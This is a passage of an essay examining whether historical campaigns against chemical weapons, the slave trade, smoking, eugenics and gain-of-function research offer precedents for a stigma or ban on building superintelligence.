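Arms Control Association's *Perilous Paths* warns that law enforcement can shade into counterinsurgency and low-level conflict. The exemption has critics at home too. Arms Control Law's *From irritant to tear-gas* describes American politicians and civil rights leaders calling for a ban on using these chemicals for crowd control.

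### When one system serves every purpose

The purpose test works best when a harmful use differs from peaceful ones in quantity, form or place. Inspectors can look for more of an ingredient than peaceful uses require, for chlorine inside a bomb, or for tear gas on a battlefield.

People could apply a similar test to some uses of AI. They can condemn someone who uses a language model to design a nerve agent without condemning students who use it for chemistry homework. But both may be using the same model in the same data centre. Using a lot of computing power is also poor evidence of bad intent, because it can make a model better at both medicine and weapons design.

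A more basic problem is that superintelligence could do harm even if nobody had a harmful purpose. Its makers might lose control of it while trying to cure diseases or make money, and both aims would count as peaceful under the chemical weapons treaty. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk is a closer comparison than a gas attack. The spores escaped because a filter was missing, and they would have been just as deadly if the laboratory had been using them purely for defensive research.

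Ordinary users are also more closely connected to the development of AI than swimmers are to chemical weapons. A subscription to an AI model may help pay for its more capable successor, while a ticket to a swimming pool doesn't pay for research into poison gas. Campaigners who use AI every day can therefore be accused of hypocrisy in a way that opponents of gas attacks aren't for drinking chlorinated water.

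Sarin is a more promising precedent than chlorine for campaigners against superintelligence. Governments tightly restrict its production, even for peaceful purposes, because it has so few legitimate uses. Campaigners could argue that superintelligence should be treated like sarin and ordinary AI like chlorine, if they could explain how to tell the two apart. They also share an advantage with the delegates who agreed to give up gas shells in 1899, since nobody has built superintelligence yet. But those delegates agreed because they thought they were giving up very little, and few governments are likely to think that about superintelligence.

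## Has a widespread, profitable practice ever become taboo?

Slavery was common, legal and very profitable, but it became taboo. Britain, which dominated the slave trade, gave up much more by abolishing it than governments did by renouncing gas shells in 1899. Smoking has become partly taboo. It is still legal, but in many countries people no longer smoke in offices, restaurants or aeroplanes. If people could stigmatize only rare acts, the campaigns against slavery and smoking should not have got far.

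### Why abolitionists attacked the trade before slavery itself

In the 1790s, slave traders transported roughly 771,000 people to the West Indies, the United States and Brazil. Kaufmann and Pape (1999) report in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that British ships carried 52% of the captives who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar.

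Most Britons had thought slavery immoral since at least the middle of the eighteenth century, but hardly anyone campaigned against it before the 1780s. When the abolitionist Thomas Clarkson went to Bristol in 1787 to collect evidence, he found that people there talked openly about the slave trade and seemed to detest it, but they had no particular demand to make, and nobody thought of abolishing it.

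In May 1787, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London. The next month they discussed whether to oppose the slave trade, slavery itself or both. According to Harmer's chronology of the campaign, Granville Sharp wanted to include slavery, but the other members thought they might lose everything if they aimed at both. They also expected that ending the trade would undermine slavery anyway. They reasoned that planters who could no longer buy people from Africa would have to be less brutal to those they already held, and might gradually grant them rights.

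The committee had three reasons for starting with the trade. Planters could not accuse it of interfering with their property. Parliament had an undisputed right to regulate commerce, but its right to interfere in the colonies' internal affairs was doubtful. And the government could enforce a ban on the trade with warships and customs officers, while nobody could make sure that planters in the middle of an island obeyed a law about how they treated people.

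The last reason is good evidence for the discreteness hypothesis, because the committee gave it before the campaign had achieved anything. A voyage had a ship, a captain and a port of departure, and an officer who boarded could see whether there were captives below. Cruelty on a plantation was a matter of degree and went on every day, out of sight. But the other two reasons had more to do with property and law than with visibility, so discreteness only partly explains why the trade was a better target.

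Discreteness also can't explain why the campaign began when it did, since slave voyages had been just as easy to count a century earlier. Kaufmann and Pape point instead to the growth of the Dissenters, Protestant groups outside the Church of England, and to the loss of the American colonies in 1783, which many people saw as God's punishment.

### Making the victims visible

Few Britons had seen a slave ship's hold. Clarkson rode 35,000 miles to gather evidence, much of it from sailors in the slave ports, according to Quakers in the World's *Anti-Slavery*. In Bristol he learned that the ship *Brothers* was struggling to find a crew because 32 crewmen had died on its previous voyage. Deaths like these gave people who cared little about Africans a reason to object to the trade.

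The committee's seal showed a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" In 1789 the committee published a plan of the slave ship *Brooks* that showed rows of people lying side by side on the decks. Readers could understand the conditions from the plan much faster than from a witness's description.

Keck and Sikkink argue that campaigns do best against bodily harm with a clear culprit. This can help explain why the public responded, but not why the committee targeted the slave ships first, since plantation slaves also suffered bodily harm from identifiable people.

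In 1788 abolitionists sent Parliament 102 petitions against the slave trade. In 1791 and 1792 they sent 519, with about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost a fifth of the adult male population. Some petitioners expected to lose money. In 1789, 769 cutlers from Sheffield wrote that abolition would probably cost them exports to Africa, but that they supported abolition anyway.

The House of Commons passed bills to abolish the slave trade in 1792 and 1793, but the House of Lords shelved them. War with revolutionary France then made conservatives suspicious of every reform, and Parliament did not ban the trade completely until 1807. Kaufmann and Pape argue that conservatives accepted the ban partly because it made them look responsive to the public and was easier to concede than votes for more people or equal rights for Catholics.

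### Did Britain act against its own interests?

In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that slavery on the sugar islands was already declining and that ending it served British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape say that Seymour Drescher and other historians have discredited this thesis. The British West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% between 1803 and 1807, when Parliament was abolishing the slave trade. Over the next 35 years, British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

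Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it about 1.8% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Only 0.05% went on the navy, diplomacy and courts. Most of the rest was lost business, so the total depends on a guess about how much Britain would have earned if it had kept trading in slaves. About 5,000 British people also died in the campaign, mainly from disease.

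Economic interest still mattered. Campaigners called the slave trade bad policy as well as unjust, and Clarkson argued that it enriched only a few people and killed sailors. Slave owners and traders were rich, but Kaufmann and Pape cite estimates that they could rely on only about 20 to 36 members of the Commons in the years before abolition. An industry with more political allies might have survived longer.

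The cost also doesn't prove that Britons acted out of concern for Africans. Many Dissenters feared that God would punish the whole nation for tolerating slavery, and they saw the planters as allies of the church and aristocracy that oppressed them at home. Their moral convictions were sincere but partly about Britain. Similar convictions may have kept the policy going. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study in which Gwee and Tan examined parliamentary votes on withdrawing the naval patrols and found that members supported the patrols mainly for ideological reasons.

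### Sixty years of enforcement

Other countries followed Britain's example more slowly than abolitionists had hoped. Slavers escaped the Royal Navy by sailing under another country's flag, and from 1811 to 1850 they still shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic every decade, about two-thirds of the number in the 1790s.

A British naval squadron patrolled off West Africa from 1819 to 1869. Britain negotiated treaties that allowed it to search foreign ships, and when persuasion failed it began searching Portuguese ships without permission in 1839 and Brazilian ones in 1845. Brazil enforced its own ban on the slave trade in 1850 after a short war with Britain, and Cuba did so in 1867. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes a growing international consensus, particularly from the mid-1840s, that slavery was a "crime against humanity". Much of the international stigma therefore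 developed after decades of pressure from the world's strongest navy, as someone who explains norms by power would expect.

Ending the trade did not end slavery, as the committee had hoped it would. Parliament had to abolish slavery separately in 1833, after an election in which Dissenters held the balance of power. Slavery was a pervasive way of life in the colonies, but ownership was also a legal status, so a law could end it on a particular date. The law still made most of the freed people work for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

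Parliament voted £20 million in compensation for the slave owners. The national debt was already more than twice the country's annual output, and officials expected to need a 4% rise in taxes for ten years to cover the payment. The money bought off some of the people with the most to lose, an option campaigners against a profitable technology seldom have.

People found it much easier to condemn slave ships than to stop buying what slaves produced. For years Britain taxed foreign sugar more heavily than sugar from its own colonies, which cost consumers over £5 million a year. In 1846 Parliament decided to equalize the duties, so slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil became cheaper in British shops. Four years later it rejected a motion to withdraw the West African squadron. Britain was paying sailors to stop slave ships while its people bought sugar from the plantations those ships supplied.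 This fits the discreteness hypothesis, although cheap sugar also benefited far more Britons than the slave trade did.

### How smoking became something people did to others

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesman on public health, published a report that found that smoking causes lung cancer in men. A committee had spent 14 months studying the evidence. *Blowing Smoke*, by the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, quotes the report's conclusion that the danger was serious enough "to warrant appropriate remedial action". More than two in five American adults smoked at the time.

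| Year | American adults who smoked cigarettes |
|---|---|
| 1965 | 42.4% |
| 1974 | 37.1% |
| 1985 | 30.1% |
| 1995 | 24.7% |
| 2005 | 20.9% |
| 2015 | 15.1% |
| 2025 | 9.1% |

The figures up to 2015 come from the American Lung Association's *Adult Smoking Rate Trends By Sex, Race, and Age*, and the latest official figure comes from *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026). *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low* (Brenan, 2026) reports a separate Gallup poll that found a cigarette smoking rate of 11% in 2026, equal to Gallup's record low. In the same poll, 17% of Americans said they smoked marijuana, so Americans have not turned against smoking in general.

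The long decline in smoking isn't proof of stigma, because much else changed too. *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook* (Stobbe, 2026) attributes the decline to taxes, higher prices, smoking bans and education, as well as to changing views about smoking in public. The change in where people smoke is better evidence of stigma.

At first the medical case against cigarettes concerned harm to smokers themselves, and a smoker could reply that this was nobody else's business. The U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Involuntary Exposure to Tobacco Smoke* (2006) describes how researchers gradually undermined that reply. In 1972 the government warned that smoke in the air caused discomfort and might harm people with heart or lung disease, but few policies changed. By 1982 only three studies of second-hand smoke and lung cancer had been published, too few to settle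 the matter.

In 1978 a polling firm told the tobacco industry that public concern about second-hand smoke was "the most dangerous development" so far to the industry's viability. The firm expected people to support more restrictions as they came to believe that smokers were harming others.

In 1986 the Surgeon General, C. Everett Koop, concluded that second-hand smoke caused lung cancer in healthy nonsmokers. That same year, the National Research Council estimated that being married to a smoker raised a nonsmoker's risk of the disease by about 25%. Koop wrote that smokers' right to smoke "ends where their behavior affects the health and well-being of others". A year later, Gallup found for the first time that most Americans favoured banning smoking in all public places.

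The argument about second-hand smoke was very effective even though second-hand smoke kills far fewer people than smoking as a whole. In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American nonsmokers. A later Californian estimate, which included heart disease, was about 50,000. Smoking as a whole kills nearly 500,000 Americans a year, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026). People accepted restrictions to protect bystanders that they might have resented if the only aim had been to protect smokers from themselves.

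Smoking therefore supports the visible-victims explanation better than the discreteness hypothesis. Even so, the campaign needed a rule that people could apply, and it found one in banning smoking in particular places. Everyone on an aeroplane can see who has lit a cigarette, and nobody has to judge the smoker's motives. A rule that smokers should be considerate would have led to arguments about what counted as considerate.

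Koop also found that separating smokers from nonsmokers within the same air space reduced nonsmokers' exposure to smoke but did not eliminate it. This weakened the case for smoking sections, much as the lack of a natural stopping point had weakened the case for a few small nuclear weapons. Tobacco companies continued to recommend courtesy, separate seating and better ventilation, all matters of degree. Congress banned smoking on domestic flights of up to two hours in 1988, then extended the ban to domestic flights of up to six hours in 1990 and to international flights to and from the United States in 2000.

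### Winning one city at a time

The first restrictions on smoking came before the proof that second-hand smoke caused cancer. Arizona limited smoking in several public places in 1973, when the main complaint was still that smoke was unpleasant. Minnesota passed a broader law in 1975 that also covered workplaces (Minnesota Department of Health, *Minnesota's Clean Indoor Air Act turns 50*, 2025). The medical evidence later strengthened the movement behind these laws.

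After tobacco companies helped to defeat statewide ballot measures in California in 1978 and 1980, campaigners turned to cities and counties. They asked only for rules that local people were ready to support, and usually waited until most of a council was on their side. Stanton Glantz, one of the movement's leaders, thought such laws worked only if they could "sanctify a change in public attitudes". Once a few towns had banned smoking in restaurants without putting them out of business, other towns were easier to persuade.

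By 1988 nearly 400 local laws restricted smoking. More than 110 localities had completely banned it in at least one kind of setting before Vermont became the first state to do so, in 1993. The chairman of the tobacco company Brown and Williamson had warned in 1986 that the industry could lose the fight "in bits and pieces". Local rules built a norm against smoking through something close to salami tactics. Each was too small to justify a national battle, but together they changed what people considered normal.

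The industry responded by lobbying for state laws that stopped towns from adopting stricter rules. In 2006, 42 years after the first Surgeon General's report, laws requiring smoke-free workplaces still covered only 29% of Americans.

Smoking is still not fully taboo. More than 24 million American adults smoke, and the industry spends about $8 billion a year marketing cigarettes in the United States. Smoking beside a colleague's desk is much closer to taboo. Some of the stigma has also spread from smoking to smokers. *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?*, a study using Norwegian data, cites evidence that efforts to make smoking seem abnormal have helped to stigmatize the remaining smokers, including people who have tried and failed to quit.

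### What campaigners against superintelligence could not copy

The campaigns against slavery and smoking both took decades and depended on finding an identifiable step, such as a slave voyage or a cigarette lit indoors, within a much larger practice. Supporters of a "No New Fossil" norm are trying something similar by opposing new coal, oil and gas projects. Enforcement, by the Royal Navy in one case and restaurant managers in the other, mattered more than good substitutes. Free labour produced more expensive sugar, and the American smoking rate had halved by 2005, before e-cigarettes were common.

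But slavery and smoking were already doing harm when people campaigned against them. Clarkson could interview sailors who had seen people die, and by 1992 officials could combine 31 studies of lung cancer and second-hand smoke. Even the postwar rejection of eugenics followed crimes that people could document. Superintelligence hasn't harmed anyone yet. Campaigners can point to harm from existing AI, but they must still argue that a more capable system would do something much worse. If the public waits for the kind of evidence it had about cigarettes, it may get it only after a catastrophe.

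Slavery and smoking also did harm roughly in proportion to how many people took part. Every slave voyage the navy prevented spared its captives, even while hundreds of others continued, and every smoker who quit made the air a little cleaner, so a norm could do a great deal of good long before everyone obeyed it. With superintelligence, a norm that stopped nine companies out of ten might only delay the danger if the tenth succeeded. The slave trade continued for sixty years after its largest participant withdrew, and a ban on superintelligence that was broken as widely would probably fail.

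## Did the rejection of eugenics end a scientific programme?

An attempt to build superintelligence would depend on research, unlike slave trading or smoking. The best-known research programme to become disgraceful is eugenics, the attempt to improve human populations by influencing who has children. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883, and for about fifty years many educated people saw eugenics as the practical side of the study of heredity. Hardly any scientist would accept the label now. But geneticists still study how heredity affects disease and intelligence, and companies sell parents predictions about their embryos, so it is unclear how much the stigma stopped.

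### When eugenics was respectable

By the First World War, the Eugenics Education Society in London had more than 1,000 members, including many doctors, politicians and clergy. Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026), in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, trace its ties to the new science of genetics. Arthur Balfour, a former British prime minister, welcomed delegates to the first international eugenics congress in 1912 and later became the first president of the Genetical Society, the professional body for British geneticists. Karl Pearson, professor of eugenics at University College London, founded the journal *Annals of Eugenics* in 1925. In the United States, the Carnegie Institution ran a Eugenics Record Office from 1910. Rockefeller money helped build a German institute for human heredity and eugenics, which opened in 1927.

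R. A. Fisher developed statistical methods that researchers still use, helped to create modern evolutionary theory, and supported eugenics from his student days until his death in 1962. His career is hard to reconcile with the way scientists and historians often dismissed eugenics after the Second World War as the work of cranks.

American states turned the idea into policy. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907, and *Expertise and the “new science” of eugenics* reports that 26 states had passed one by 1927. The early laws were legally weak, so the superintendent of the Eugenics Record Office drafted a stronger one. Virginia adopted a close copy in 1924, according to *Medical genetics and genomic medicine in the United States of America*.

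Virginia officials then chose to sterilize Carrie Buck, who lived in a state institution. They considered her, her mother and her daughter feeble-minded. The US Supreme Court upheld the order on 2 May 1927, as Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell* records. DNA Learning Center's *Buck vs. Bell Supreme Court Decision* reproduces the opinion, in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". According to Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell*, 31 states eventually had sterilization programmes, which sterilized almost 70,000 people, about 20,000 of them in California.

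Nazi Germany went much further. Its sterilization law of July 1933 covered nine conditions, from schizophrenia to chronic alcoholism. Special courts decided each case, and the authorities could use force on anyone who resisted (German History in Documents and Images, *Law for the Prevention of Offspring with Hereditary Diseases*). The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Biological State* estimates that the courts ordered the sterilization of 400,000 people and notes that hundreds of women died from the operation. Nearly all the better-known German geneticists, psychiatrists and anthropologists sat on these courts at some point.

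### How much did science refute?

Eugenicists of the 1910s and 1920s worried a great deal about "feeble-mindedness". The American psychologist Henry Goddard claimed that it was a recessive trait, meaning a child has it only if both parents pass on the same defective gene. Later scholars found bias and fabrication throughout his research.

Suppose, though, that Goddard had been right. Let q be the share of all copies of the gene that are defective. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, a fraction q² of the population has two defective copies and is therefore affected. If none of the affected people have children, the share of defective copies after n generations is:

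qₙ = q₀ ÷ (1 + n × q₀)

The table starts with 1,000 affected people in every 100,000, which makes q₀ equal to 0.1.

| Generations of sterilizing everyone affected | Affected people per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 826 |
| 3 | 592 |
| 10 | 250 |
| 100 | 8 |
| 306 | 1 |

Progress slows because healthy carriers, who are not sterilized, have most of the defective copies of the gene. Their share is 90% at the start and more than 99% by the end.

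In 1917 the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett calculated that reducing the condition from 3 in 1,000 people to 1 in 100,000 would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years. Opponents of eugenics quoted this result, but Punnett was a committed eugenicist and concluded only that the movement would have to find the carriers too. Fisher replied in 1924 that sterilization could reduce the condition by 17.4% in one generation and by over 40% in three. Both calculations follow from the formula, but sterilization can look useful or futile depending on whether one considers the first few generations, as Fisher did, or the hundreds that followed, as Punnett did.

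The more damaging criticism was that feeble-mindedness was not a single inherited condition. The British doctor Lionel Penrose studied 1,280 patients and concluded in 1938 that mental disability had many causes, some genetic and some environmental. He later used Fisher's own statistical methods to argue that slightly better living conditions could easily outweigh any genetic effect of the poor having more children than the rich.

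Aylward and colleagues argue that better genetics did not end eugenics, because eugenicists kept adapting their arguments to new findings. Scientific refutation could also show only that sterilization would not achieve its aim, not that the aim was wrong. Sterilizing Carrie Buck against her will would have been just as cruel if one gene really had caused feeble-mindedness.

Still, eugenics lost some ground before anyone knew about the Nazi death camps. In July 1931, two years before the German law, the British Parliament rejected a bill on voluntary sterilization by 167 votes to 89. That year the biologist Lancelot Hogben published an attack on the science behind eugenics. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had already written that many American eugenic measures had about as much basis in science as the Inquisition had in the gospels. The Carnegie Institution closed the Eugenics Record Office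 in 1939.

Geneticists were more willing to object as individuals than as a profession. In 1934 a member of the Genetical Society, with Nazi claims about Jews in mind, proposed that it should be able to comment on claims about heredity in the press. The society voted the idea down ten to five. Haldane, then its president, sympathized but feared that a public protest would split the society.

### The name went before the operations did

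Sterilization continued in the 1930s despite criticism from leading geneticists. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, rates rose in some American states during the Depression because officials hoped to spend less on institutions and poor relief. Finland, Norway and Sweden passed new sterilization laws in the same period.

The Nuremberg trials made Nazi medicine notorious, but they did not condemn eugenic sterilization in general. When American judges tried German doctors in 1946 and 1947, the charges covered murder and experiments on prisoners, including tests of methods for mass sterilization, but not the routine operations performed under Germany's 1933 sterilization law. Calling those operations a crime would have been awkward for Americans while their own states had similar laws.

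UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, attacked a different part of the programme. Its first statement on race, in 1950, described race as more of a social myth than a biological fact. Some geneticists and anthropologists objected, so UNESCO commissioned a second statement and published it with criticisms in 1952. Fisher, one of the critics, insisted that human groups differ in their innate intellectual and emotional capacities.

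These statements were about ranking races, so someone could accept them and still want to discourage disabled people from having children. UNESCO's first director-general, the biologist Julian Huxley, was a eugenicist. In a 1946 pamphlet on the agency's purpose, he conceded that radical eugenics would be politically impossible for many years, but wanted the subject studied so that what was then unthinkable might become thinkable. He evidently recognized that a taboo was forming and hoped it would be temporary.

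Scientists changed the names of their institutions gradually. Penrose became professor of eugenics at University College London in 1945 and avoided using the department's letterhead. In 1954 he renamed *Annals of Eugenics* as *Annals of Human Genetics*, and by 1963 he had removed "eugenics" from the department's name too. *Mapping the postwar legacies of eugenics in socialist countries* notes that a new journal called *Eugenics Quarterly* began publication in 1954, the same year Penrose renamed his journal. The American Eugenics Society kept its name until 1973.

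Sterilization continued well after many of these changes. Nordic university departments renamed themselves in the 1950s, but *Race biology* reports that abolishing the sterilization laws took about another 15 years. Sweden kept its law until the mid-1970s. Milestone Documents' *Buck v. Bell* notes that Virginia repealed its compulsory sterilization law only in 1974 and that the Supreme Court has never officially overruled its 1927 decision. North Carolina's programme lasted until 1977.

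Japan passed its eugenics law in 1948, after the Nuremberg doctors' trial. One stated purpose was "to prevent the birth of inferior descendants". The Supreme Court of Japan's *Case seeking state redress* (2024) describes a 1953 government notice under which restraint, anaesthetics or deception might be permissible when patients resisted. In 1954 and 1957, officials complained that doctors were performing fewer operations than planned. In 1960, a mother took her pregnant daughter, who was deaf, to a hospital, where doctors ended the pregnancy and sterilized the daughter. They treated the mother's consent as the daughter's.

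In 1975, Japanese high school textbooks still praised the government's efforts to improve the nation's heredity (The Independent, *Japan’s top court declares defunct forced sterilisation law unconstitutional*, 2024). Parliament removed the eugenic provisions from the 1948 sterilization law in 1996, after doctors had sterilized about 25,000 people, but the government continued to maintain that the operations had been legal. On 3 July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the law had been unconstitutional and that the social conditions of 1948 could not justify its purpose. The Japanese news report *旧優生保護法の補償審査、第20回部会で49件中23件を認定* (春夏冬, 2026) states that 933 sterilized people had been approved for compensation of 15 million yen each by the end of September 2026.

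The sterilisation programme is a difficult case for the discreteness hypothesis. Each operation was a recorded event with a date, a patient and a surgeon, and the government complained that there were too few operations. Outsiders could have condemned the programme decades earlier, but few people listened to the victims, and the law made the operations seem legitimate. A discrete act can still go unpunished if people don't see its victims as wronged.

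### What exactly became taboo?

State coercion eventually became stigmatized. A government that now announced a plan to sterilize disabled people for the good of the nation would disgrace itself in most of the world. But coercion has not disappeared. *'Dysgenic fertility' is an ideological, not a scientific, concept* cites sterilizations without free and informed consent in many countries this century, mostly of people from marginalized groups.

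Ranking races by innate ability is also heavily stigmatized, at least in science. In 2019 Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, once the site of the Eugenics Record Office, revoked James Watson's honorary titles after he repeated his claims about race and intelligence, even though he had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA.

Selecting for genetic traits is much more acceptable. Pregnant women in many countries can have tests for Down's syndrome and other chromosomal conditions, and some end the pregnancy after a positive result. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) says that most European countries also offer tests for rare inherited diseases, especially to couples at higher risk. Some disability campaigners see this as eugenics. Supporters reply that the decision belongs to the parents and that nobody is trying to improve the population. If all selection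 of heritable traits were taboo, public health services could hardly offer these tests as ordinary care.

Companies that rank embryos are a harder test. In IVF, doctors fertilize several eggs and choose which embryo to transfer to the womb. A company can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of a large number of genetic variants:

score = sum of (copies of each variant × its estimated effect)

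Parents can then choose the embryo with the best score for, say, heart disease or intelligence. Two American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, brought such services to wide attention in 2025. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026), Nucleus tells customers it can help them "have your best baby". It screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and offers predictions about height, eye colour and intelligence.

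Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus's model projects a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, choosing the top embryo would gain parents only about 7 points on average, because without the test they would on average get one from the middle of the range. Even that gain depends on the predictions being accurate.

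Critics call the new service eugenics. Ball (2026), in *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, calls it sinister. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that these companies pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, points out that some families can already buy a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Porneso adds that professional organizations call the companies' promises premature and reckless, though scientists are divided.

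Defenders of embryo selection think the comparison with eugenics misses what was wrong with eugenics. *Against Designer-ish Babies* (Pelliccioni, 2026) opposes a 2026 Economist article in praise of "designer-ish babies", and summarizes the article's argument as being that parents just want the best for their children. The philosopher Julian Savulescu made a stronger claim in 2001, that parents have a moral reason to choose the child they expect to have the best life. In the defenders' view, Carrie Buck suffered because the state overrode her wishes, and a ban on embryo selection would also override parents' wishes about reproduction.

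That reply is convincing about the companies' intentions but less so about pressure. The Supreme Court of Japan ruled that even operations with the patient's formal consent had in effect been forced, because the law singled people out as inferior and did nothing to ensure that they agreed freely. Parents who choose an embryo today are far freer. But if most of their neighbours had their embryos ranked, refusing might start to look irresponsible even without a law.

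The discreteness hypothesis fits this case better than it fit sterilization. There are thousands of choices between avoiding a fatal childhood disease and choosing a slightly taller child, including modestly reducing the risk of diabetes or depression. In *Embryo testing*, Ilic (2026) asks where to draw the line now that tests reveal more about embryos than is clinically useful. Banning all selection would draw a clear line, but it would forbid tests that many people value. British law draws an artificial line by letting clinics test embryos only for serious conditions that a regulator has approved, much as the chemical weapons treaty uses lists.

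The objection that embryo selection is premature is also temporary, because it may persuade people while the scores are poor but gives them no reason to object once the scores improve. Opponents who think that choosing children for their intelligence is wrong in itself would do better to argue that now. The 2025 statement against superintelligence similarly calls for a conditional prohibition.

### Did the programme end or change its name?

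On one reading, stigma ended a scientific programme. Its university chairs, societies and journals disappeared or changed their purpose, and governments gave up trying to breed better populations. On the other reading, the stigma attached to coercion and the name "eugenics", while the science continued as human genetics. Otmar von Verschuer, who had directed the German eugenics institute during the war, became a professor of human genetics at Münster in 1951. In a 1948 reference for him, Fisher had written that the Nazis sincerely wished to benefit the German people by eliminating "manifest defectives".

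The second reading fits the evidence better, though it can understate the change. Under Penrose, the London laboratory moved away from family pedigrees and statistical surveys towards medical research aimed at treating and preventing disease. Researchers kept many of the methods but gave up the goal of improving the population. That was a real achievement, even if companies now selling embryo scores have brought back part of that goal for individual families.

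Mass atrocity probably did the most to discredit the word "eugenics", because after 1945 anyone who used it risked being compared to the Nazis. Scientific refutation mattered more within genetics, where it let researchers abandon eugenics without leaving their field. Neither explains the timing of eugenics laws very well, since Japan passed its law after the atrocities and much of the refutation. Economic change may also have contributed to the decline of eugenics. *Is routine prenatal screening and testing fundamentally incompatible* cites the argument that eugenics in Britain lost its purpose when economic growth and the welfare state eliminated the class of paupers it had targeted.

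The partial success still mattered a great deal, because most of the harm in eugenics came from what governments did to people, and geneticists could go on studying heredity without sterilizing anyone. Superintelligence is different if the danger lies in the system the research produces. A stigma that removed the word and the most offensive uses but left the research intact would then leave most of the danger in place.

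## Why did gain-of-function research stay contested?

Gain-of-function research gives an organism an ability it did not have before. Some of it could make a virus or bacterium more dangerous to people, and critics have been trying to stop that part since 2011. They object to the research itself, whereas the stigma on eugenics attached mostly to coercion and to the word "eugenics". In 2026 the US government banned federal funding for the research it considers dangerous, but many scientists in the field still reject the ban.

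### What the term covers

Taken literally, "gain-of-function research" covers much of modern biology. Drug companies make insulin with bacteria that carry the human gene for it, and vaccine manufacturers adapt flu viruses to grow well in chicken eggs. Hardly anyone objects to either. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* defines the term more narrowly as altering infectious agents or toxins to increase their ability to cause disease, spread or infect new hosts. Scientists do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines.

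Even the narrower meaning covers plenty of work that worries almost nobody. For instance, many human viruses don't make mice ill, so researchers adapt them to mice to test treatments. Critics mainly worry about a small set of experiments that could produce a pathogen able to cause a pandemic.

### From bird flu to a funding pause

The argument became public in 2011. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. In December an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work.

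In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in their efforts to make H5N1 more transmissible, which ended up lasting about a year. They said they wanted time to explain the benefits of their work, and didn't admit any wrongdoing. The advisory board changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and both groups published in full in 2012.

Accidents in government laboratories revived the argument in 2014. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax, and scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. That October the government stopped new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible through the air in mammals. About 20 projects stopped, though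 NIH later let roughly half resume. The Verge Today (2017) reports that NIH used the pause to decide how to review such proposals, and lifted it after three years because it considered the research important for public health.

A review framework replaced the pause. Under it, a government panel would review any project likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen that could both spread widely among people and make them severely ill. Reason (2025) reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. The small number of reviews could mean that dangerous proposals were rare, or that funding agencies seldom referred them.

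### How large are the risk and the benefit?

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby tried to put numbers on the danger. They multiplied the chance that a year's work in one laboratory would start a pandemic by the number of people it might kill:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance of a pandemic × deaths in the pandemic

"Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens" uses the past record of laboratory infections to estimate a 0.01% to 0.1% chance that a year of gain-of-function research in one laboratory would start a pandemic. If a pandemic killed 20 million people, a 0.01% chance would mean an average of 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year. If it killed 1.4 billion, a 0.1% chance would mean an average of 1.4 million, which few experiments could justify.

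Fouchier replied that Lipsitch and Inglesby had ignored his laboratory's special precautions. He calculated that an accident there would lead to onward infection about once in 33 billion years, whereas their figures imply a pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 years. Fouchier's number is hard to believe because it leaves little room for mistakes that nobody has thought of. But Lipsitch and Inglesby based their estimate on accidents in other laboratories with other pathogens, so it may not have applied to his.

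The two sides also disagree about the benefits. Virologists argue that knowing which mutations help a virus spread helps health officials decide what to look for in birds and which vaccines to prepare. Critics reply that viruses may evolve differently in nature than in the laboratory, and that researchers can learn much of this from safer experiments. In January 2023 more than 150 virologists published a defence of their field, arguing that gain-of-function methods had contributed to vaccines and treatments. Both sides could be right, since much of the virologists' case is about the value of the methods in general and the critics' case is about a few of the experiments.

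### COVID-19 and the meaning of a word

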